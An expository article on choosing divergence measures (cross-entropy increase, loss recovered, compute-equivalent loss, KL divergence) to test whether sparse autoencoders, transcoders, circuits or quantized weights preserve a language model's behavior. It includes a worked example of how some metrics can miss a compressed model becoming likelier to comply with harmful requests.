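# Choosing a divergence measure to judge whether a replaced model component preserves behavior

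## What is replaced, and what is compared

Researchers often replace part of a language model with something simpler, either to understand that part or to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. To check whether the model still behaves as it did, they compare the original with the replaced model, which is the same network with one or more components swapped for a substitute. Faithfulness is the degree to which the replaced model gives the same outputs as the original. Researchers must choose how to measure it, and the common measures can rank the same two replacements in opposite orders.

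### From a text to a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt whose right continuation is "Berlin". The model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and drawing a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling.

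Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in between. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (usually "MLP", for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at one position. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

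$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The intermediate vectors go by the name of activations, and most of the replacements described below change some of them.

A single logit means little by itself. Adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability where it was, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out. The difference between two logits does have a meaning, because it equals the log-ratio of the two probabilities: $z_i - z_j = \ln(p_i/p_j)$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two probabilities lie one nat apart when one is about 2.72 times the other. (Divergences between a model and a good substitute can be small enough that *SHq* (2026), on a method for storing weights in fewer bits, reports them in thousandths of a nat.)

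Equal changes in logits can produce very unequal changes in probability. If one token's logit rises by 2 and the others stay fixed, a probability of 0.001 rises to about 0.007, while a probability of 0.30 rises to about 0.76. The first change is tiny as a difference but large as a ratio. This explains much of the disagreement between measures, since some depend on differences in probability and others on ratios.

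### What researchers put in place of the original part

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) gives the standard form. An encoder maps the activation $x$ to a much longer list of feature strengths, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training pushes most of the list to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$. Researchers hope that the few active features are easier for a person to read than the raw vector. The rebuilt $\hat{x}$ never quite equals $x$, so to find out how much the error matters, they run the model up to the chosen layer, substitute $\hat{x}$ for $x$, and run the remaining layers.

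Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but an SAE reproduces the activation it receives, while a transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and reproduces the block's output. A transcoder therefore replaces the block's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. They replaced one block at a time.

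Replacing all the blocks at once is harder, because each transcoder then receives input that the earlier ones have already distorted. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this for an 18-layer model at Anthropic, using transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. Their largest version gave the same most probable next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The prompts were demanding, since they kept only those that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 97% to 99% agreement for transcoder versions of four Qwen-3 models, measured at one point in a fixed output format. These tests differ too much for the two figures to show how the transcoders compare in quality.

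Ameisen and colleagues also build a version that makes no output error on a given prompt by adding back whatever the transcoders missed on that prompt and freezing the attention patterns. They warn that even this version may work by different mechanisms than the original, and they test for that separately by disturbing both models and comparing the responses. Equal outputs on a prompt are therefore weaker evidence about how the model works than they may seem.

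Testing a circuit replaces much more of the model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a small set of components, and the links between them, that can do a given task nearly as well as the whole model or at least recover much of its performance. In one of their tasks, copying, the model should continue A B C D … A B C with D. To test a circuit, researchers keep it intact and ablate the rest of the model by overwriting each remaining component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages over a dataset and puts the result on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with everything ablated.

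Researchers can define a circuit to include either every outgoing connection of the chosen components or only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two laboratories could therefore publish the same circuit diagram but test quite different replaced models.

In patching, the substitute is an activation from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one, and checks how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the overwritten activation carried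 information about the landmark. The two prompts share their grammar and topic, so patching components that deal only with those should make no difference. A large change is useful in this experiment because it shows where the model carries the information, whereas with an SAE or a transcoder it means that the substitute has failed.

Quantization stores the model's weights (the fixed numbers learned in training) with fewer bits each, so that the model takes less memory and runs faster, not so that people can understand it. Four bits allow only 16 distinct values, too few to cover both the large and the small weights of a whole layer, so many formats give each small group of weights its own scale factor. *Shifter Quantization* (Huang, 2026) calculates that one common format, which attaches an eight-bit scale to every 16 four-bit values, uses 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with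 35 billion parameters shrinks from about 70 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits to about 20.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the community has published hundreds of quantized versions of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running a full set of benchmarks on each would be impractical, so people pick a version by its divergence from the 16-bit original or by how well it predicts a standard text. The choice of measure therefore affects which version they use. Other ways of compressing a model, such as deleting weights or whole layers, raise the same problem.

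Comparing the new activation with the old one, which is possible for most of these replacements, is a poor guide to how much the output changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes a substitute for MLP blocks that keeps only the most active neurons and corrects the result with a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this substitute reproduced the activations substantially worse than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token distribution closer to the original. Evidently, some of what the transcoders reproduced more accurately did not affect the model's behavior. The measures that matter for faithfulness therefore compare outputs.

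### Comparing the two models on the same text

Here $p$ is the original model's next-token distribution and $q$ is the replaced model's. Comparing them is simple at a single position but takes more care over a whole text, because two models that each write freely soon produce different text. If the original continues with "Rome" and the replaced model with "the", every later prediction is based on a different context, and we can't tell how much of a later difference comes from the replacement and how much from the changed context.

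Teacher forcing removes this problem by running both models on one fixed text, so that at every position both receive the same preceding tokens, regardless of what they would have generated. The term comes from training. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits it to Williams and Zipser (1989) and describes a model that learns to predict each token from the true preceding text instead of from its own earlier guesses. Teacher forcing also takes little compute, since one pass through the model yields the predictions for every position. *SHq* compares distributions this way at about 500,000 token positions in web text.

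The fixed text can come from a person or from the original model. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used both kinds to compare 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. Each position in the text gives one $p$ and one $q$, and so one value of the chosen measure. Researchers usually report the average of these values, but they disagree about which texts and positions to include.

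Teacher forcing can miss differences that matter in use, when a model continues from its own words and an early difference can grow. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) points out that, in ordinary prediction, a low loss under teacher forcing does not by itself imply good generated output. With a replaced model, the concern is greatest where one token determines the rest of the answer. Suppose the original nearly always opens its reply to some request with "Sorry" and the replaced model sometimes opens with "Sure". Teacher forcing on the original's refusal shows a change in probability at the first position, but both models are then given the rest of the refusal, so the comparison never includes what the replaced model would have written after "Sure".

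Felicio separates three stages that end-to-end tests mix together: how far the distribution moves, how many token-level decisions change as a result, and how those changes lead to different answers. Teacher forcing covers the first two but not the finished answers.

### What should the replaced model match?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) divides faithfulness tests into the comparisons they make, the method for assessing each one, and the rule for combining the assessments. Researchers who agree to compare two models at the same positions in the same text can still disagree about what a good replacement should preserve at each position.

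One view is that the replaced model's predictions should match the text. Language models are trained to predict real text, so a replaced model that predicts it as well as the original has kept what the model learned in training. Dunefsky and colleagues took this view when they measured faithfulness by the rise in prediction loss, and Karvonen and colleagues use a rescaled version of that measure in their benchmark. However, a replaced model can predict a text as well as the original overall while behaving differently, for instance by predicting some tokens better and others worse.

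Others want the replacement to match the original's whole distribution, including the probabilities of tokens that did not come next. The original is then the standard even where it is wrong, so a replacement that improves on it counts as diverging. That is reasonable for someone who wants to explain the original model, including its errors, but less obviously so for someone who wants a smaller model that works. Nikolić and colleagues find prompts on which a quantized model succeeds and its original fails.

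Another option is to match only the model's decisions, meaning the tokens it would emit. Felicio gives the example of software that stores a model's answers for reuse, or that checks whether a new version still gives the old answers. In these cases, a shift in probabilities does no harm as long as the model emits the same token.

Finally, someone may care mainly about particular outcomes. In the patching example, the outcome is "Rome" versus "Paris". A company that releases a compressed chatbot may care whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, but not whether the wording of the refusal changes.

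An invented case shows how much these views can differ. A model is about to produce the first token of its reply to a harmful request. Real vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens, so this example groups them into four kinds and treats each kind as one token: those that begin a refusal, those that begin to comply, those that hedge, and everything else. Two candidate replacements, A and B, change the original's distribution as follows.

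| First token of the reply | Original | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.880 |
| Comply | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Hedge | 0.089 | 0.189 | 0.089 |
| Other | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Replacement A moves probability from refusing to hedging and does not change the probability of complying. Replacement B shifts a smaller amount away from refusing, but all of it goes to complying, which becomes 21 times as likely. If a thousand users sent this request and the program sampled each reply, the original and A would each begin to comply about once, and B would about 21 times.

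Common measures differ on whether A or B is closer to the original. A has changed its usual reply more than B has, and people get the usual reply on most requests, though anyone thinking only of the harmful request will probably pick A at once.

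## Matching the text: cross-entropy increase and loss recovered

The cross-entropy increase depends on one probability per position, the one that each model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. If $x_t$ is that token at position $t$, and the text has $N$ positions, then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl[-\ln q_t(x_t)\bigr]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\bigl[-\ln p_t(x_t)\bigr]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}$$

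The two averages are the cross-entropy losses of the replaced model and the original (forecasters call this penalty the logarithmic score). The original's loss must be subtracted because even an excellent model can't predict every word, so a perfect copy of the original would still have a loss well above zero. An increase of 0.1 nats means the replaced model gives the actual next token about 10% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. Some papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that removing a single SAE feature can raise GPT-2's perplexity by 17%, which is an increase in loss of about 0.16 nats.

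In the refusal example, if the text continues with a refusal, the cross-entropy increase is $\ln(0.900/0.800) = 0.118$ nats for replacement A and $\ln(0.900/0.880) = 0.022$ nats for replacement B. By this measure, B is about five times closer to the original. The increase doesn't depend on where the lost probability went, so B's would still be 0.022 if it had moved that probability to hedging.

Loss recovered is the same quantity on a percentage scale. With $L_p$ for the original's loss, $L_q$ for the replaced model's, and $L_0$ for the loss when the component's activation is set to zero,

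$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{L_q-L_p}{L_0-L_p}$$

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give this form in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and credit the measure to earlier work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. An SAE that always outputs the zero vector gets 0%, and one that reproduces every activation exactly gets 100%. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead defines its score as the fraction alone, without subtracting it from 1, so a score of 0.02 there corresponds to 98% in the form above.

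### Why score against the text at all?

Pretraining lowers this same loss, so if it rises when an SAE is inserted, the SAE has dropped something the model was using to predict text. Nobody has to decide which behaviors matter. If a compressed model predicts the text better than the original, the increase is negative, which counts in its favor. The measure also requires storing only one number per position for the original model, whereas comparing whole distributions requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary from both models.

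Whether a replacement should preserve the probabilities of tokens that did not come next is more contentious. In a 2024 discussion of how SAE errors alter a model's predictions, one interpretability researcher objected to loss recovered because a faithful reconstruction should preserve all the probabilities, while the loss depends only on the probability of the true next token. Another doubted that SAEs should be that faithful. This researcher argued that if the original model gives the correct token much more probability than the replaced model does, the original is probably doing something interesting that the SAE missed. Differences on other, random tokens may be little more than noise, and an explanation could be better without them. The second researcher was torn, though, and thought we might well want an explanation when the original is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is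 wrong.

The researcher who had run the experiment accepted the concern but thought that KL divergence already dealt with most of it. Forward KL weights each token's log-ratio by the original model's probability for that token, so changes to tokens that the original considers improbable hardly count. A plain squared difference of log-probabilities would weight all tokens equally, which would make the noise objection much stronger. The researcher added that good baselines are needed to find out how much divergence is just noise.

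This reply seems right about the long tail of the vocabulary, but the objection still has some force because a model can also have arbitrary preferences among fairly probable tokens. In the extreme case, an untrained network outputs a definite distribution on every input, and matching it would mean explaining preferences that are all arbitrary. However, the noise argument gives no way to tell arbitrary preferences from learned ones. A change in the model's most probable token is hard to dismiss as noise, and it may not show up in the loss.

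The choice between KL divergence and cross-entropy increase may matter less in practice than in theory. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured both for SAEs of different sizes, with the number of active features fixed. Each followed a clean power law in the SAE's reconstruction error, so a larger SAE that improved on one measure also improved on the other. This pattern could break when they changed the number of active features after training. So even if the two measures agree within one family of SAEs, they may disagree for replacements that fail in different ways.

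### How changes cancel

Let $r$ be the distribution from which the text's next token comes. The cross-entropy of $q$ against $r$ splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i r_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i r_i \ln r_i + \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{q_i} = H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(r)$ is the uncertainty in the text itself, and it is the same whichever model makes the prediction. It drops out when we subtract the original's cross-entropy:

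$$\Delta = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$$

At a single position where we know the next token, $r$ puts all its probability on that token, and the formula reduces to $\ln(p(x)/q(x))$ as before.

The cross-entropy increase compares how far each model is from the text. It doesn't measure how far the models are from each other, just as knowing that two towns are each 50 kilometers from a third doesn't tell you the distance between them. If $q$ is as far from the text as $p$ is, the increase is zero, and if $q$ is closer, the increase is negative, however much the two models differ.

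Suppose there are only three tokens, the original gives them $p = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$, and the replaced model gives $q = (0.3, 0.1, 0.6)$. The text continues with the first token. Both models gave it 0.3, so the increase is exactly 0 and loss recovered is 100%. Yet the forward KL is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6}=0.5\ln 6\approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

and the total variation is $\tfrac12(0+0.5+0.5)=0.5$. Under greedy decoding the original would emit the second token here, and the replaced model would emit the third.

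Changes in loss can also cancel when averaged over a text. The increase would have been $+1.79$ nats if the second token had come next, and $-1.79$ nats if the third had. In a text where these two continuations are equally common, the average increase is zero even though the loss changes greatly at every position. Checking the loss at each position would reveal this, but it would not help with the case above, where the increase is already zero at the single position.

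The refusal example shows what such cancellation could hide. The increase for each possible next token, in nats, is:

| Next token in the text | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.118 | 0.022 |
| Comply | 0 | −3.04 |
| Hedge | −0.753 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 |

B is 21 times as likely to comply as the original model, so its cross-entropy is much lower on replies that comply. Suppose the test text consists of harmful requests, nearly all followed by refusals. If one reply in 137 complies instead, the gain on that reply cancels the small losses on the rest, and B's average cross-entropy increase is zero. If more replies comply, B appears better than the original. Web text could plausibly contain that much compliance, since most writers on the web have no policy of refusing. The average correctly measures how well B predicts such a text, but it is a poor guide to whether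 the model still refuses.

None of this can happen on average if the text is sampled from the original model itself. In that case $r = p$, the term $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ vanishes, and the expected cross-entropy increase equals the forward KL. On human text, the two measures are equal only if the original model assigns the text its true probabilities, although people sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

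### Why the zero baseline flatters

Loss recovered has all of these problems, plus one with its denominator. Most SAEs work on the residual stream. Setting it to zero deletes everything the earlier layers computed about a position, including which token is there, and gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. The resulting loss is enormous, which makes the denominator large. As Gao and colleagues point out, a substitute can then explain the model's behavior very poorly and still get a high score.

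Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.5 nats and zeroing the residual stream raises it to 10.5, close to the loss of about 10.8 for a model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. Each percentage point of loss recovered then corresponds to 0.08 nats. A replaced model with a loss of 3.3 gets 90%, even though on average it gives the actual next token less than half the probability that the original did.

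The scale also varies across the network. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) found that SAEs on the residual stream of the Gemma 2 models raised the loss consistently more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though all three reproduced their activations about equally well. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that one block contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output has little effect on the rest of the network. For the same reason, deleting one block raises the loss much less than deleting the stream. If zeroing an MLP block raises the loss by only 0.2 nats, then 90% recovered there means an increase of 0.02 nats, compared with 0.8 in the example above. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem by using the raw increase as their main measure.

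The baseline is harmless when ranking substitutes on one model, layer and text. $L_p$ and $L_0$ are then constants, so loss recovered gives exactly the same ranking as the raw increase. But it can make a large improvement look small. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations after removing the direction that accounted for most of the variance, then added that direction back afterwards. This reduced the cross-entropy increase by up to 44%. If an SAE started at 98% loss recovered, a 44% reduction would raise it only to 98.9%, a change a reader could easily miss.

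Comparing two loss-recovered percentages as a ratio can make a large difference in cross-entropy increase look small. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested SAEs in which most decoder weights are fixed at zero. On Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest had 293 times fewer learned decoder values than an ordinary SAE, and its loss recovered was 84% of the ordinary SAE's. Both scores depend on the zero baseline. If the ordinary SAE recovers 95%, for example, the small one recovers about 80%, and its cross-entropy increase is about four times as large.

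Replacing the activation with its average instead of zero gives a milder baseline. But authors must then specify which text the average comes from, and their scores can't be compared with older scores that used zero.

### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues instead estimate how much of the original model's pretraining compute (the computation used to train it) would be enough to train a model with the same loss as the one with the replaced component. When they inserted their largest SAE (16 million features) into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss against the zero baseline, but a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have the same loss.

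They differ so much because progress gets more expensive as the loss falls. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of removing chosen knowledge from models, notes that going from a loss of 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2. Zero ablation puts most of its scale in the cheap region. To convert a loss into compute, researchers train a series of models and fit a curve. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which measures the harm from repeated training data, uses

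$$L(C)=E+KC^{-\gamma},\qquad C^*(L)=\left(\frac{K}{L-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $C$ is compute, $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and $K$ and $\gamma$ set the height and steepness of the curve. Applied to a replaced model, the share of compute that survives is

$$\frac{C^*(L_q)}{C^*(L_p)}=\left(\frac{L_p-E}{L_q-E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

If the original is 0.6 nats above the floor $E$ and $\gamma$ is 0.15, an increase of 0.06 nats gives the loss of a model trained with 53% of the compute. *Internal Data Repetition* similarly found that, in practice, a 2% to 4% rise in loss was equivalent to losing roughly 19% to 33% of the compute.

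The main complaint about this measure is the work involved. Cross-entropy increase needs only the two models and a text, while the conversion also needs a good scaling curve for the original's family, which is hard to fit precisely. The result depends heavily on the floor. In the example above, if the original were 1.2 nats above the floor and $\gamma$ stayed the same, the surviving share would be 72% instead of 53%. *Internal Data Repetition* fits three parameters to six training runs, which it describes as the limit of what the data can determine, although its 33% figure held up when single runs were left out. Defenders of the measure answer that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them.

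The compute figure also depends on where the substitute sits, since an SAE on an attention layer does less damage than one on the residual stream. The raw increase has the same problem, and one could rescale the compute figure by a baseline. A more serious limitation is that the figure still comes entirely from the loss on the text. Every cancellation described above therefore affects it too, and a damaged GPT-4 with the loss of a much smaller model needn't behave like that smaller model.

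*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a less demanding method based on the original model's own training curve. It finds when the original had the same validation loss as the replaced model, and reports the share of total training compute used by that point. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the method being tested as splitting a model's weights into simple subcomponents, only a few of which should be needed on any one input. The original's loss was 2.71, and the decomposed model's was between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the test masked the subcomponents. When the test masked none of them and excluded only a leftover part, the decomposed model's loss matched the original's at about 82% of its training compute.

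The paper compares this with Gao and colleagues' 10%, the only other published figure its authors knew of. I don't think the difference between the two figures means much, because they come from different models and quite different kinds of replacement. The training-curve method also tends to give larger percentages, because a model halfway through a long training run usually has a higher loss than one trained to completion on the budget used by that point.

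Few SAE papers have adopted the compute scale. The 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues uses loss recovered with the zero baseline. They call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Mendoza-Smith (2026) and Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same measure. Others, including Delisle and Tan, report the raw increase in cross-entropy. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also reports it, and plots it against how easily the features can be interpreted.

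Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Loss recovered was close to its final level even at the small budgets, with a modest gap at 5 million. The features were still far from settled. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million closely matched a feature of the 500-million-token version. They conclude that an SAE learns early what it needs for reconstruction. They may be right, but these SAEs replace the residual stream, where the zero baseline compresses differences in loss recovered the most. Raw cross-entropy increases would better show how close the small budgets come to the final level.

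Even with a better baseline, the score would not test the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On both cross-entropy and KL divergence, these SAEs came close to fully trained standard ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

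## Matching the original's whole distribution: KL divergence

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token that came next in the text. It has two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Forward KL, on the left, is the average log-ratio of $p$ to $q$, weighted by the original's probabilities. Reverse KL is the average log-ratio of $q$ to $p$, weighted by the replaced model's probabilities. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

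Because of the weights, forward KL is large when the replaced model rarely does something that the original often does. Reverse KL is large when the replaced model often does something that the original rarely does. In the refusal example, the tokens contribute as follows, in nats:

| First token of the reply | A, forward | A, reverse | B, forward | B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.106 | −0.094 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
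| Comply | 0 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.064 |
| Hedge | −0.067 | 0.142 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.044 |

B is closer to the original than A is by both measures. Under forward KL, the term for compliance is slightly negative because B gives that token more probability than the original does. B's forward KL is positive only because B gives refusing less probability than the original does. Under reverse KL, compliance is the only positive term, and it makes B's total almost as large as A's.

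### Small changes in the logits

When the replacement is good, KL has a simple approximate form. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in token $i$'s logit. The softmax function then gives $q_i = p_i e^{\delta_i}/\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}$. Taking the log-ratio of $p_i$ to $q_i$ and averaging it under $p$ yields an exact formula, which *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) derives for quantized models:

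$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[e^{\delta}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$$

Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing, so we can shift the $\delta_i$ until their average under $p$ is zero. The last term then disappears. For small changes, $e^{\delta}\approx 1+\delta+\delta^2/2$, whose average is 1 plus half the variance of $\delta$. Since $\ln(1+x)\approx x$ for small $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$$

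Forward KL is therefore about half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original's probabilities. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax, so the variance must be divided by $T^2$, as *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) shows.

The formula has no term proportional to $\delta$. *IO-SVD* (2026), on compressing weight matrices, explains this through the gradient of forward KL with respect to the logits, which is $q-p$ and so vanishes when the models agree. Halving every logit error therefore cuts a small KL to about a quarter. The formula also weights errors by $p$, so raising one logit by 1 gives a KL of about 0.12 nats if the token's probability was 0.3, but only 0.0007 nats if it was 0.001.

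Reverse KL has the same quadratic term as forward KL, according to a derivation in *JuDi* (2026), so the choice of direction hardly matters for small changes. But the changes must be small for rare tokens too. For replacement A, the quadratic approximation gives 0.031 nats, and the true forward KL is 0.039. For B, it gives 0.005, but the true values are 0.017 forward and 0.044 reverse. B raised the logit for complying by about 3, and at that size the approximation greatly underestimates the exponential. It is least accurate when an unlikely token becomes many times more likely.

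### How KL relates to the loss on a text

When the text is sampled from the original, the cross-entropy increase equals forward KL only on average. On a single next token $y$, the change in loss is

$$\ln\frac{p_y}{q_y}=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathbb{E}_p[\delta]-\delta_y$$

an identity that *DV-Lens* (2026) proves. The last two terms cancel when averaged over such text.

Even on the original's own text, calculating KL from the full distributions is less noisy than averaging the change in loss, $\delta_y$, whose variance is about twice the KL. If the KL is 0.01 nats at every position, the change in loss has a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats per position, and reducing the standard error to 0.001 nats takes about 20,000 independent positions. With the full distributions, researchers can calculate the 0.01 directly at any position. In practice, KL varies between positions, so they still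 need many of them, but they avoid the extra noise from the choice of next token.

KL divergence and perplexity often agree well on human text. In *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026) built all 64 possible mixtures of layers from GPT-2 and its smaller copy DistilGPT2. Across these models, KL from GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.955 with perplexity on Wikipedia text. For BERT and DistilBERT, the correlation was 0.981, with perplexity adapted for models that fill in missing words.

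This agreement may not hold for retrained models. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) compares two ways to repair a model after four-bit quantization. Training it on the actual next tokens brought its cross-entropy close to the 16-bit original's but left a significant KL between the two models. Training it to minimize KL from the original brought the divergence almost to zero. The first model's similar loss is misleading if a company wants its tests of the original's behavior to carry over.

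### Choosing layers by KL

Kangaslahti and colleagues also tested KL as a guide for building models. They started with a small "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher", then replaced the student's layers one at a time with the teacher's corresponding blocks. They call this layer patching, but it swaps in whole layers, not activations from another input. At each step, their algorithm tried every remaining replacement on 64 text samples and kept the one with the lowest forward KL from the teacher.

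Kangaslahti and colleagues then repeated the procedure with perplexity or the cosine similarity of last-layer activations instead of KL. On two Qwen3 models and Pythia-6.9B, cosine similarity gave much worse results. Perplexity did about as well as KL on many classification tasks, but KL was more consistent, especially when the models had to generate answers. They expected KL and perplexity to be similar, because a strong teacher already predicts text well.

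The KL-guided order beat all 200 random orders on Qwen3-4B, but it was not the best order for every model. On Pythia, replacing layers from first to last gave higher classification accuracy overall. On Llama-3.2-3B, the KL method did badly until the researchers forced it to start by replacing the first layer. These weaker results may come more from the search than from KL, since choosing the best single replacement at each step can miss layers that work well only in combination.

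### How large is a given KL?

A KL of 0.1 nats is hard to judge without a baseline. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Wes Gurnee, posting as wesg, compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the true activation. Gurnee substituted each into the model across 2 million tokens and measured forward KL from the original model's predictions.

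In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random errors, depending on the layer. The loss increased by a similar factor. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAEs tend to make activations too short, but shortening the true activation by the same amount caused almost no KL, so the damage in the residual stream came from the direction of the error. The gap remained when the test changed only one token's activation, so errors building up across positions can't fully explain it.

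wesg suggested that the random baseline might be too easy. If real activations vary mostly in some directions and the model ignores the others, much of a random error goes where it can do no harm. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with errors that pointed along the difference between two real activations, or between two random ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These caused KL much closer to that of SAE errors. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same, though the comparison varied considerably between layers.

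The original measurement therefore still holds, but it is weak evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, because an ordinary error in a realistic direction can do about as much damage. It also adds to the evidence that reconstruction error is a poor guide to changes in the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski's work adds to that evidence too, since extra terms that improved their substitute's reconstruction of the activations did not improve KL.

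KL is less suited to showing how a model responds to very small errors. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, studied "activation plateaus", regions around an activation where small disturbances have little effect. They measured the distance between final-layer activations because KL plots tended to obscure the plateaus. This is likely because KL grows quadratically for small logit changes, so its curve starts out flat even if the logits change steadily from the first step.

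### Training substitutes to minimize KL

If KL measures the damage a substitute does, researchers can train the substitute to reduce that KL. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for SAEs on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They ran each "end-to-end" SAE's output through the rest of the frozen model and trained the SAE to lower the KL from the original's predictions, rather than to match activations. They also penalized the SAE for using many features.

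With the same number of active features, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. In one comparison where both raised the loss by about 0.145 nats, the end-to-end SAE used an average of 28 features per token, compared with 69 for the ordinary SAE. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

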